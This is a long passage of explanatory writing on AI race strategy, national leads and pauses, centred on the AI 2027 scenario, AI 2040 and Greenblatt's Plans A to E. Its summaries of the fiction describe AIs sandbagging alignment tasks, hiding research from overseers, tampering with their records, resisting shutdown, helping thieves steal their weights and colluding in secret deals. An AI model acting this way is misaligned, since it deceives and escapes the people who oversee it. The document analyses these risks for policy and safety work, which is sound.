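Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that the United States might never get to use a large lead because its rivals would attack first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The third author is the same Eric Schmidt whose think tank had asked for moonshot programs. Their argument has four steps:

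1. A country that builds and controls superintelligence could dominate every other country. If it loses control, it endangers them all.
2. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop it in either case.
3. They have many ways to do so. They can bribe insiders, corrupt the training data, hack the cooling systems or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers.
4. The country can't hide or fully protect such a large project, so it should expect an attack before the work is finished.

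"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The paper says it already exists, because sabotage is much easier than defense. A training run can fail for many innocent reasons, which would help disguise an attack. Putting a data center underground could make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers or disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

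"Superintelligence Strategy" argues against the Commission's proposal by imagining a desert compound where top researchers work toward a strategic monopoly, using chips that the government has diverted to them. Satellites could easily see the compound, and China would not wait for the result before acting. This project is more centralized than the one the Commission recommended, which mentions only contracts and supply priorities. But any project that openly raced to AGI would give China much the same reason to act.

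The paper also disagrees with Harris and Harris about security, arguing that protecting research against another superpower is unrealistic and would do more harm than good. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, according to the paper, and forcing them out would send their skills abroad. Harris and Harris see many of the same people as a security risk. If both concerns are justified, the United States could lose part of its lead whether it keeps or dismisses these researchers.

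*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a voluntary pause, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger one. It suggests that fear of sabotage could instead delay superintelligence on both sides. Once relations improved, countries could develop it slowly under joint supervision.

### What the threat of sabotage means for a pause

Harris and Harris also expect sabotage, but they think China would attack a private company close to superintelligence just as readily. If they are right, the threat of sabotage is an argument against any American attempt to reach superintelligence first, whether or not the companies merge. But a merger would put more at stake in each attack. If the project had one main site, a six-month outage could cut a nine-month lead to three months, while an attack on one of three separate companies would leave the other two working.

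*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising but limited. Sabotage would probably slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently, and each attack could lead to a military conflict. The standoff would also become very unstable if both countries made their projects nearly immune to hacking and other sabotage, because only missile strikes could then stop them. The security that Harris and Harris want could therefore leave China to choose between losing the race and bombing a data center.

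If deterrence works, both countries slow down, and safety researchers get extra time without either country needing a lead to spend. But that time lasts only while each side fears the other, and it could end suddenly if either side thought its defenses had become good enough.

A government could still spend a lead on safety under the threat of sabotage, but the threat affects how it would have to do so. A leader that stopped short of superintelligence and let rivals confirm this would give them less reason to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend inspections for a similar purpose, so that countries can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. A secret pause wouldn't have this effect, because China would see only a huge data center still running. A pause also wouldn't reassure China much if everyone expected the United States to go on to build superintelligence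 afterward.

### Whether the reasons to race are reasons to cooperate

In *The Manhattan Trap* (January 2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had made the related argument that the beliefs that lead a country to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a country about to lose the race might go to war to stop its rival. A system that powerful might also escape its makers' control, and whoever commanded it could use it against their own democracy. So the winner could lose the security and freedom it had raced to protect.

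They conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

Carlsmith's earlier figures describe a trust dilemma. His imaginary country sees a 50 percent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Suppose it would be sure to finish first if it raced, and let t be the chance that its rival holds back. Racing then carries a risk of 50 percent, while holding back carries a risk of

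10t + 60(1 − t) = 60 − 50t percent

Holding back is safer whenever t is above 0.2, so such a country should hold back even if it sees only a 30 percent chance that its rival will do the same.

But the result depends on the government's own estimates. If it put the risk of building superintelligence first at 5 percent and kept the other figures the same, it would race regardless of what its rival did. Like Tegmark's objection to the entente strategy, Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore most persuasive to leaders who already think superintelligence is dangerous to its owner.

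Harris and Harris reject any agreement that relies on trust. They report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they point to Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles. They would accept an agreement backed by technical proof of compliance, such as chips that let others monitor their use and shut them down remotely. These chips are years away, but they want a national project to help develop them.

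A lead could also make an agreement less risky for the country that is ahead. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China, both countries agree to stop, and inspectors would discover cheating within three months. If China restarted in secret at its normal pace, the United States would still be at least six months ahead when it found out. If the lead were only two months, China could overtake the United States before the inspectors noticed. On this view, the best use of a national lead might be to take the first risk in an agreement that could allow a pause much longer than the lead.

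### Sharing the project between governments

Some researchers have suggested that several governments should build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) collects papers and notes on how desirable this would be and what the best achievable version would look like. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the arguments and includes a plain-English draft treaty. It tentatively calls such a project both feasible and desirable. It describes its specific proposals as almost certainly wrong in places, but makes them concrete so that people can judge whether the idea might work.

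An international project could reduce the danger Forethought saw in a single Western one, because no government would control it alone. It could also end the race among its members. If American, British and Japanese developers worked in the same project, for example, none of them could gain by continuing while the others stopped. Only the project's lead over countries outside it would matter.

The members would still have to agree on when to spend that lead. If any member could order a pause, stopping would be easy, but one nervous government could use up the lead too early. If every member had to agree to a pause, a single government that wanted to race could block it. Majority voting would avoid both problems, but the United States might not accept it while it supplied most of the chips and researchers. Unless China joined, it would have the same reasons to compete with the project or sabotage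 it as it would if the project were American.

Forethought published the series in January 2026 and said it didn't plan to continue most of this work.

### What the government did instead

The Trump administration accepted the idea of a race but did not create a unified national project to win it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 stated that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and called itself a roadmap for winning. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found progress on most of the plan's 103 recommendations, though the promised infrastructure, energy and exports were still to come.

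The government has some power to direct these companies. The DX rating that the Commission wanted comes from rules under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Hendrycks and colleagues expected a Manhattan Project for AI to use the same law to obtain chips.

In early 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic unless it lifted its restrictions on the Pentagon using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage or spying.

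The dispute was about how the military could use an existing model, not how fast Anthropic should build the next one. But it matters to the argument for a merger, which assumes that a government with authority over the companies would be more willing than they are to slow down. Here the government threatened to use its authority because a company was too cautious. A merged project would give officials like Hegseth much more control, and no separate company could refuse.

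## April 2025: the slowdown branch of the AI 2027 scenario

Researchers who argued over a national project said little about how a decision to slow down would come about. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes one such decision. An American company with a two-month lead over its Chinese rival finds signs that its best AI is working against it. The company carries on in one ending, while in the other a committee of executives and officials votes to slow down, and the United States spends its lead.

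### How the authors built the scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, and Romeo Dean. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting program, and Dean was then a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and rewritten from the start. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 onward, AI systems do most of the AI research in the story, and those trends are a much weaker guide. AI 2027 says events after that point could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than it describes. It also draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than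 100 people.

They chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year for AGI in their forecasts, although their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for when an AI could do all of a company's coding. But Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026.

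Writing a scenario like this is a good way to find gaps in a plan. A recommendation to spend a national lead can leave out who votes, what evidence they have and what China does the following month, but a month-by-month story has to include these details. The story doesn't show that the outcome is likely. If a good ending required five independent events, each with a 70 percent chance, all five would happen only about 17 percent of the time. Tabletop exercises have a similar limit, since people may choose differently in a game than they would in office.

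### The compute behind a lead of a few months

In the scenario, OpenBrain is the leading American AI company and DeepCent the leading Chinese one. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. The Chinese government then starts merging the research of the country's AI companies, and in February 2027 it steals the weights of OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-2. By August DeepCent is only two months behind.

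In a later blog post, *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project explained why it expected the United States to stay ahead. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. But many companies share the American chips. Google, which probably had the most compute, had only about 15 percent of the world total, and OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent. If China put 10 of its 15 percentage points into one project while the leading American company had 15 to 20 percent, the fivefold national advantage would shrink to between 1.5-fold and twofold for the leading projects. The project estimated the resulting American lead at three to six months through 2028. That is longer than in the scenario, where the lead shrinks to two months by August 2027 and disappears in December.

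Many readers thought AI 2027 underestimated China. The project replied that Chinese factories would not make large numbers of advanced chips until the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforced its export controls well. It expected American companies to find enough electricity through 2028. It agreed that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion did not come until the 2030s. One reader was surprised that the scenario left out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025 or 2026, which could have changed all these estimates.

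The reply about talent is weaker. In the project's model, having a thousand times as many researchers, all as good as the best in the field, speeds up progress only 25 times, because experiments need compute. The post concludes that having two to four times as much talent would barely help China. But if returns diminish at a constant rate, the same figures imply that a fourfold increase would nearly double the speed of research. The true effect is probably smaller, because the model also assumes the extra researchers are unusually good. The project's better argument is that algorithmic ideas leak so easily between the two countries that neither could keep a large advantage in them.

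OpenBrain's American competitors are further behind than DeepCent. In July 2027 they are releasing models nearly as good as the ones OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain's closest rival is therefore foreign, so its lead over other companies is also America's lead over other countries. Unlike company A in the earlier example, OpenBrain doesn't need a domestic rival to stop as well, so a decision about one company is enough to spend the American lead.

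### The committee votes six to four

In September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4, like its predecessor Agent-3, reasons in long strings of numbers that people can't read, rather than in English.

The safety team then collects three kinds of evidence against it:

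- When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks. This would make sense if the noise disrupted an effort to do those tasks badly.
- Probes, which look for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity, keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, even when Agent-4 is working on something unrelated.
- Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or remove this kind of scheming if it were there.

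None of this proves Agent-4 is misaligned, and the probes are known to give false alarms. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but fear a pause would give China the lead.

In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times. After the public outcry, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee that includes several government employees and the company's leaders. The AI Futures Project points out in its summary of the scenario that the people deciding whether to slow down stand to lose a lot of power if they do.

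The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the United States sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests more safety training and closer monitoring, so that OpenBrain can continue at almost full speed.

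The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, because of public pressure and its members' own fears.

In August, DeepCent's AI systems speed up its algorithmic research tenfold, so the two months it needs to catch up contain about 20 months of research at the ordinary human pace. But the committee has only two calendar months to use the lead, and outside researchers still have to read reports and argue about them at human speed.

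The United States slows down alone partly by choice. In August, Chinese diplomats showed interest in an arms control treaty, but American officials preferred to increase their lead. By October, China has joined public calls for a pause, but nobody on the committee seems to treat this as a reason to think China might stop too. China might, however, have lost interest once it saw a chance to catch up.

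### How the slowdown uses up the lead

| Date | What happens | Who decides | Position against DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | OpenBrain restricts and then shuts down Agent-4, and builds a weaker but more readable model, Safer-1 | The committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain's leaders accept the evidence for a shutdown | Two months ahead at the vote |
| November 2027 | OpenBrain takes over most of its American rivals' compute | The President, with the rivals' agreement | Ahead by less |
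| December 2027 | Talks with China fail | Both governments | Level |
| February 2028 | OpenBrain has Safer-3, and the United States decides to race | The President, after consulting the committee | Slightly ahead |
| April 2028 | OpenBrain builds Safer-4, a superintelligence | OpenBrain | Ahead, with DeepCent close behind |
| July 2028 | The two countries agree on a treaty | Their AI systems negotiate it and both governments accept it | Ahead |

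Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the memory through which half a million copies had been communicating, so they have to write to each other in English on Slack, an office messaging service. Weaker models read all the messages and help the alignment team find lies, which the team uses to train a lie detector.

OpenBrain had only about ten people in its secret project with real experience of aligning superhuman AI. It now brings in several dozen outside researchers. They take saved copies of Agent-4 from one and two weeks earlier, isolate them from each other, and ask each about the same interpretability research. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read an AI's internal computations. Agent-4 had kept this secret so that it could align the next model to itself instead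 of to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's leaders shut it down.

OpenBrain then returns to a design that reasons in English. Its new model, Safer-1, starts from the early training of Agent-2 and lacks the unreadable memory of the later models. Researchers avoid training its reasoning to look good, since that could teach it to hide what it is thinking. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see it plotting and stop it. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that OpenBrain uses Agent-4, the system that prompted the slowdown, to help train Safer-1 for a while, because people could hardly keep up without it.

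Safer-1 is much less capable than Agent-4, speeding up AI research by a factor of 20 rather than 70. OpenBrain has "burned their lead", in the words of the notes, by spending October building a weaker model than the one it had in September while DeepCent kept going.

### How merged compute wins it back

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders don't sue or hold out for a high price, because they get places in the merged project. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

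The merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent, while DeepCent has 10 percent. The United States has about 70 percent in total, but the remaining chips are too scattered, too hard to secure or needed for something else.

Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute gives a rough estimate of how much the merger helps. Without it, OpenBrain would have twice DeepCent's compute and work about 1.4 times as fast. If the two companies started level, OpenBrain would need almost five months to build a two-month lead. With the merger, it would have five times DeepCent's compute, work about 2.2 times as fast, and need only about seven weeks.

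In the scenario the recovery is a little slower. By February 2028 OpenBrain's Safer-3 speeds up research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's best model. American cyberattacks and the precautions they force on DeepCent also help, slowing its progress by about 25 percent in December and 40 percent in February.

Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 in the slowdown ending and in December 2027 in the race ending, so OpenBrain's two-month lead allows a delay of about four months. The extra time depends on the merged compute and the attacks on DeepCent. Without them, OpenBrain might have had to choose after two months between using an unfinished alignment method and falling behind.

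DeepCent hears what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model is also misaligned, but it doesn't slow down to check because it would fall further behind. Its researchers settle on an alignment method that seems promising and takes little time, and it fails. One country's pause has made the leading AI safer but has not made the rival's AI any less dangerous.

OpenBrain uses its time better. Its researchers can read Safer-1's reasoning to see which goals each kind of training produces, so they try many kinds until one works. In January they produce Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October.

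### The failed talks and the treaty

In December the two countries' AI systems are about equal, but China knows it will soon fall behind because the United States has five times as much compute. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. Measuring the lead only in months would leave out this compute advantage, because neither country's AI is ahead at that point.

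Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an international regulator. Inspectors could check that chips are switched off, or devices attached to the chips could report how they are being used. Each side would assume that the other had a few secret data centers. A hidden center with 5 percent of a country's former compute would do research at roughly 5 percent of the old speed. That wouldn't matter much at first, but over time it would give an advantage to whichever side was better at hiding. The main obstacle is political, because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology can keep the other from cheating. They reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls.

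OpenBrain regains its lead but does not use it for another pause. Safer-3 describes three strategies to the President: hold back and let China win, race until the United States can defeat China, or make a deal. The President chooses to race. By April, OpenBrain has built Safer-4, and some alignment researchers beg for more time. They worry that AI systems wrote most of the tests and safety arguments they now have to rely on. DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain continues and tells its AI systems to find even more capable designs.

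The fear of China that almost prevented the October slowdown therefore prevents a second one, even though OpenBrain's AI is now far more capable than Agent-4 was. Someone who wanted to use the lead at the most dangerous moment would have kept some of it for April.

Two AIs largely negotiate the July 2028 settlement. DeepCent-2, the misaligned Chinese AI, secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 agrees, and the two also design a public treaty. Under it, both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which will enforce the terms. Safer-4 tells the White House about both deals, but the Chinese government learns only about the treaty. Around 2030, China's AI systems help overthrow the Communist Party, and democratic elections follow.

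In the race ending, the United States never uses its lead over China to work on safety. OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. The successor does so well on tests that the American government uses it throughout the military and in policymaking. The successor cites the race with China whenever anyone wants to hold it back. As in the slowdown ending, the American and Chinese AI systems create a joint successor to enforce a treaty, but this one serves only the AI systems. Once robots can keep the economy going, the AI releases a biological weapon that kills everyone.

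### Whether the authors recommend the slowdown

AI 2027 says that it recommends neither ending. The race ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. The slowdown ending, which was harder to write, starts from the same bad situation and follows the path that seemed most likely to leave humans in control.

They do think the committee's vote to slow down is a better choice than racing. But they don't endorse many of the later choices, and they say the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They describe this ending as a way to "muddle through" with luck, hard technical work and virtuous people who win power struggles. They think OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like it, and they would like the companies to write out their own plans in similar detail. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that most of the people they have talked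 to at frontier companies don't expect to need a slowdown, because those people think their AI won't be misaligned.

In its post on compute, the AI Futures Project urged the United States to enforce its chip controls if the country meant to race China. But the group already preferred that both countries stop racing and agree on an international framework.

### What the slowdown ending takes for granted

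The slowdown ending requires OpenBrain to catch Agent-4's scheming in time. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a real company might easily miss such scheming, because the AI would already be somewhat superhuman at programming and AI research. They also don't know how hard the company would look. If nobody noticed the scheming, there would be no memo to leak and no reason for a vote, however long the lead was.

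It also requires alignment research to succeed within about three months. Rob Bensinger had objected that Aschenbrenner's plan needed major breakthroughs in months or weeks, an objection that applies at least as strongly here. AI 2027 answers that AI systems do most of the thinking and all of the programming, work that would take hundreds of human experts many years to do alone. People still have to judge the results. They can do so early on because Safer-1 reasons in English, but by April 2028 they can barely follow the research.

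Even if all this works and prevents an AI takeover, a committee of 10 to 20 people controls the most powerful technology in the world, and most people may have no say in what follows. In the story, the committee mostly keeps out of the 2028 election. *AI 2027* treats it as plausible that the committee would later give up its power, but also that it would use AI to end democracy. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the 2026 introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, counted an "irreversible concentration of power" as one of the scenario's two bad outcomes.

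### A shutdown order with three American companies in the race

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variation the AI Futures Project published in early 2026, changes two of the original assumptions. OpenBrain has two American rivals, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, which are only one month behind it at the start of 2027. Agent-4 also resists shutdown, which the project considers plausible for an AI of that ability.

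This time the President decides, after having the Elaris model and Agent-4 test each other under Department of Energy supervision. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. The White House still concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Elaris can continue under strict controls.

Before the shutdown, Agent-4 let Chinese hackers steal its weights without anyone in Washington knowing. In November 2027 the United States finds that it has fallen behind China, although one might expect a country with a strong second company to lose only about a month from the shutdown. The President then moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which has joined with NeuroMorph and seems to have the more trustworthy model. Elaris uses a fifth of its compute for alignment and control.

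The closer domestic race makes voluntary caution harder, but it also lets the government move the compute to another domestic developer. A single merged project would have no second model to fall back on if its best one turned out to be misaligned. In this variation, the suspect AI helps the thieves, which is a new reason to secure the labs before relying on a lead.

### From one country's lead to a joint delay

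In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, the policy recommendation it had promised. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That ten-year delay is 60 times the two-month lead in *AI 2027*, and no country could get that much time by spending its own lead.

Axios reported that several companies in different countries would continue to develop AI under a "verified slowdown". They would be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. In *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, Buteau writes that governments would first keep track of chips and large data centers and then restrict dangerous new training runs. Companies could still sell existing systems and use them for safety research. Even with these limits, only 8 percent of Americans would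 be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, rejected the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Other critics thought the plan was too weak. One reader argued that limits on data centers would not stop researchers from discovering a much more efficient algorithm that could run on modest hardware. This reader wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research. Defenders of the plan replied that it already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. They also pointed out that *AI 2040* describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which would try to delay superintelligence longer and might be better.

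Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials both learned of such an algorithm while they were monitoring each other's labs. Either government could then run a superintelligence in secret, and inspections of large data centers might not reveal it. The deal would hold only if each government feared losing control so much that it wouldn't run a superintelligence even if it suspected the other was running one. The participant thought this was possible but much harder to achieve than the original agreement.

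## October 2025: who is supposed to pause, plan by plan

The name "Plan A" was in use before *AI 2040*. In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorted plans for dealing with misaligned AI by how much political will each one needs. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project also used the letters A to D internally. Its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* explains that people often talk past each other about AGI strategy because one may have a Manhattan Project in mind, another export controls, and another shutting everything down.

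Greenblatt's plans separate the company lead from the national lead. An AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's post describes them as follows.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI capability rises slowly |
| B | The US government, which secures the lead time | 1 to 3 years | Focused safety work |
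| C | The leading AI company, which uses its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a rapid and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | None set aside | Getting research out of the AI systems and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Building political will |

In a handoff, people let AI systems take over safety research and the management of further AI development. The abstract puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E.

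### How much safety work fits into the time

Plan C's two to nine months look short to Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, he said that three months was nowhere near enough to solve alignment. A capable, misaligned AI might hide its misalignment until it no longer has to, so developers can't rely on tests to reveal each fault for them to fix. They may also have to stop and redo their training several times on the way to superintelligence, and those delays add up. Finally, alignment may keep requiring extra resources, possibly including time, just as every car needs seat belts and airbags.

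Kokotajlo expects the work to take more than a year. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade probably wouldn't be enough. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could finish in a few years. On that view, Plan B's three years might be enough if the United States already had such researchers at the start. Plan C is limited to a smaller goal, making the first AI systems that take over the research reliable enough to continue it.

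The ten-year delay in Plan A is not based on anyone's lead. Astral Codex Ten explains that *AI 2040* chose roughly this length partly because agreements break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. The paper also assumes that a country could hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, and calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. Eventually, better chips and algorithms might let someone train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, which no inspector could track.

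Plan A also gives up the lead on purpose. Companies have to publish their research, so competitors in other countries catch up while everyone is going slowly. Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under this plan at about 15 percent. Greenblatt's 7 percent covers only a takeover by AI, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Why Greenblatt would work on the worse plans

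Greenblatt considered both the risk under each plan and how likely the world is to end up in it. Plan A has the lowest risk, but he concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

A calculation with partly invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a year of campaigning made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan E one point less likely. With Greenblatt's risk figures, the overall chance of a takeover would fall by 0.68 points. Now suppose Plan D was 40 percent likely, and a year of technical work cut the chance of a takeover under that plan by two points. The overall chance would fall by 0.8 points. So a modest improvement to a likely plan can reduce the risk more than a slightly better chance of an excellent plan. If campaigning were twice as effective, it would reduce the risk more than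 the technical work.

*AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a blogger's survey of the responses, quotes Greenblatt as saying that it "isn't likely to happen" but seems worth pushing for. He thinks that even a badly executed version would help, because verification and openness about research provide much of the benefit. This need not conflict with his advice from 2025, since someone inside a company can prepare for Plan C while someone in Washington argues for Plan A.

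Others in the survey also responded to *AI 2040*. Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that Plan A would work as written, because he expected people who work with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thought trying it might still produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to choose Plan S, a full shutdown. His objection applies at least as strongly to Plans B and C, which would leave people less time to notice a wrong answer. The journalist Timothy B. Lee rejected the premise that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. If he is right, there is much less reason to spend a lead of any length on safety.

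### How Plans B and C changed by 2026

In *AI 2040*, the plan letters stand for choices that an American president might face in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo describes Plan C as burning the lead. The government introduces rules but keeps them modest enough that the United States still beats China. He thinks these rules could slow AI by no more than a few months. Plan B adds an attempt to hold China back, possibly through sabotage. Under Plan D, the companies race as fast as they can.

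In October 2025 Plan C used a company's lead, but by July 2026 it used a country's. Part of the change comes from the setting, because a president, unlike a company's board, chooses among policies. The change doesn't necessarily mean that its authors had given up on voluntary pauses.

Plan B's pause of one to three years would also require a lot from the government. In the earlier example, the domestic companies are nine months ahead of the best foreign developer. If those companies all stopped, the government would have to hold that developer to three quarters of its normal pace for the pause to last one year, and to one quarter for it to last three. In Gan's model, where speed rises with the square root of compute, a one-year pause means taking away a little under half of the developer's compute, and a three-year pause means taking away fifteen sixteenths. Export controls might achieve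 the first. The second would be extremely hard to achieve, which helps explain why the later version of Plan B includes sabotage.

Attempts to lengthen the lead can also hinder Plan A. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling around export controls may leave China's own government unsure where all of its chips are. Beijing then couldn't prove that it was keeping to an agreement, even if it wanted to. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

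### The company and national versions compared

The table compares three ways for American companies to pause. The durations for a single company and for the government are Greenblatt's.

| | One company pauses | Companies agree to pause | The government makes companies pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company's board or executives | The leaders of each company that joins | Congress, the President or a regulator |
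| Which rival counts | The closest competitor anywhere | The closest competitor outside the agreement | The best foreign developer, probably a Chinese one |
| Who must stop | That company | Every company that joins | Every frontier company in the country |
| By what instrument | A board decision | A contract between the companies, or separate contracts with a shared auditor | A law, or conditions in government contracts |
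| How long | 2 to 9 months | Up to the members' lead over everyone else | 1 to 3 years, if the government can secure that much lead time |
| What ends it early | A competitor catches up | A member cheats or leaves, an outsider catches up, or a court strikes the agreement down | China catches up, or the government changes its mind |

Government contracts are the weakest of the official instruments because they bind only the companies that sign them, while a law can cover companies that want nothing from the government. A law is also more secure than an agreement between companies. If one company refuses to join such an agreement, the others can pause only for as long as their lead over that company lasts.

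### Domestic competitors become partners, and China becomes the clock

A plan to spend the national lead requires rival American companies to stop too, whereas a company spending only its own lead has to stay ahead of them. The idea of a joint slowdown is older than this change. OpenAI suggested one in February 2023 without mentioning China as the reason. By June 2024, Aschenbrenner was writing that Western labs would have to coordinate to spend "our lead".

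Dario Amodei made both changes explicit at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was on stage with him and said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would need some coordination. Amodei also wished for more time. When the moderator told him that he could just slow down, he said he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and it would be very hard to make an enforceable agreement with them. But if the United States stopped selling chips to China, he said, the competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

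In this answer, Amodei treats a commercial rival as somebody he can make a deal with, and China as what determines whether the deal is possible. His answer also leaves out two difficulties. Unless other American companies joined, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could pause only for as long as their lead over the next company lasted. And China would still make progress without American chips, so the two companies could pause for longer, but not indefinitely.

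In the first arguments about a pause, in 2023, Eric Schmidt cited China as a reason not to pause at all, and Alexander used it in a hypothetical example to set the length of a pause. In Kokotajlo's Plan C, officials instead judge every rule with China in mind, because the rules together must not delay the United States by more time than it can spare.

American decisions help put China in this position. In each of *AI 2040*'s short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States fails to reach an agreement with China. Kokotajlo says the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance. The United States can then slow down only as much as its lead allows, a limit that inspections might have removed.

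### Companies wait for the government, and the government waits for China

By July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the people building AI in America increasingly agreed that progress might soon have to slow down, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI.

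Fortune (2026) reported that the letter didn't ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause. He thought the companies wanted the option to pause later, with support from a third party.

Anthropic had taken a similar position that June. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that stopping alone would only put a different company in the lead.

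These statements allow for a pause but make it depend on somebody else. The argument that nobody can stop alone is also stronger for some companies than for others. A company that is level with its competitors falls behind as soon as it stops. A company with the two-to-nine-month lead in Greenblatt's Plan C can stop for a while and still be ahead, so it doesn't have the same excuse until it has used up that lead.

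The government's half of the argument appears most plainly in a work of fiction, *AI 2040*. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, officials can see that AI is getting out of hand, but analysts keep telling them that China will gain a dangerous advantage if America slows down or regulates alone. The Trump administration's actual plan of July 2025 described AI as a race for global dominance. Real officials would probably give the same answer if companies asked them to order a pause, though this is an inference. If so, companies and the government can each call a slowdown desirable and cite the other, or Beijing, as the reason it hasn't happened.

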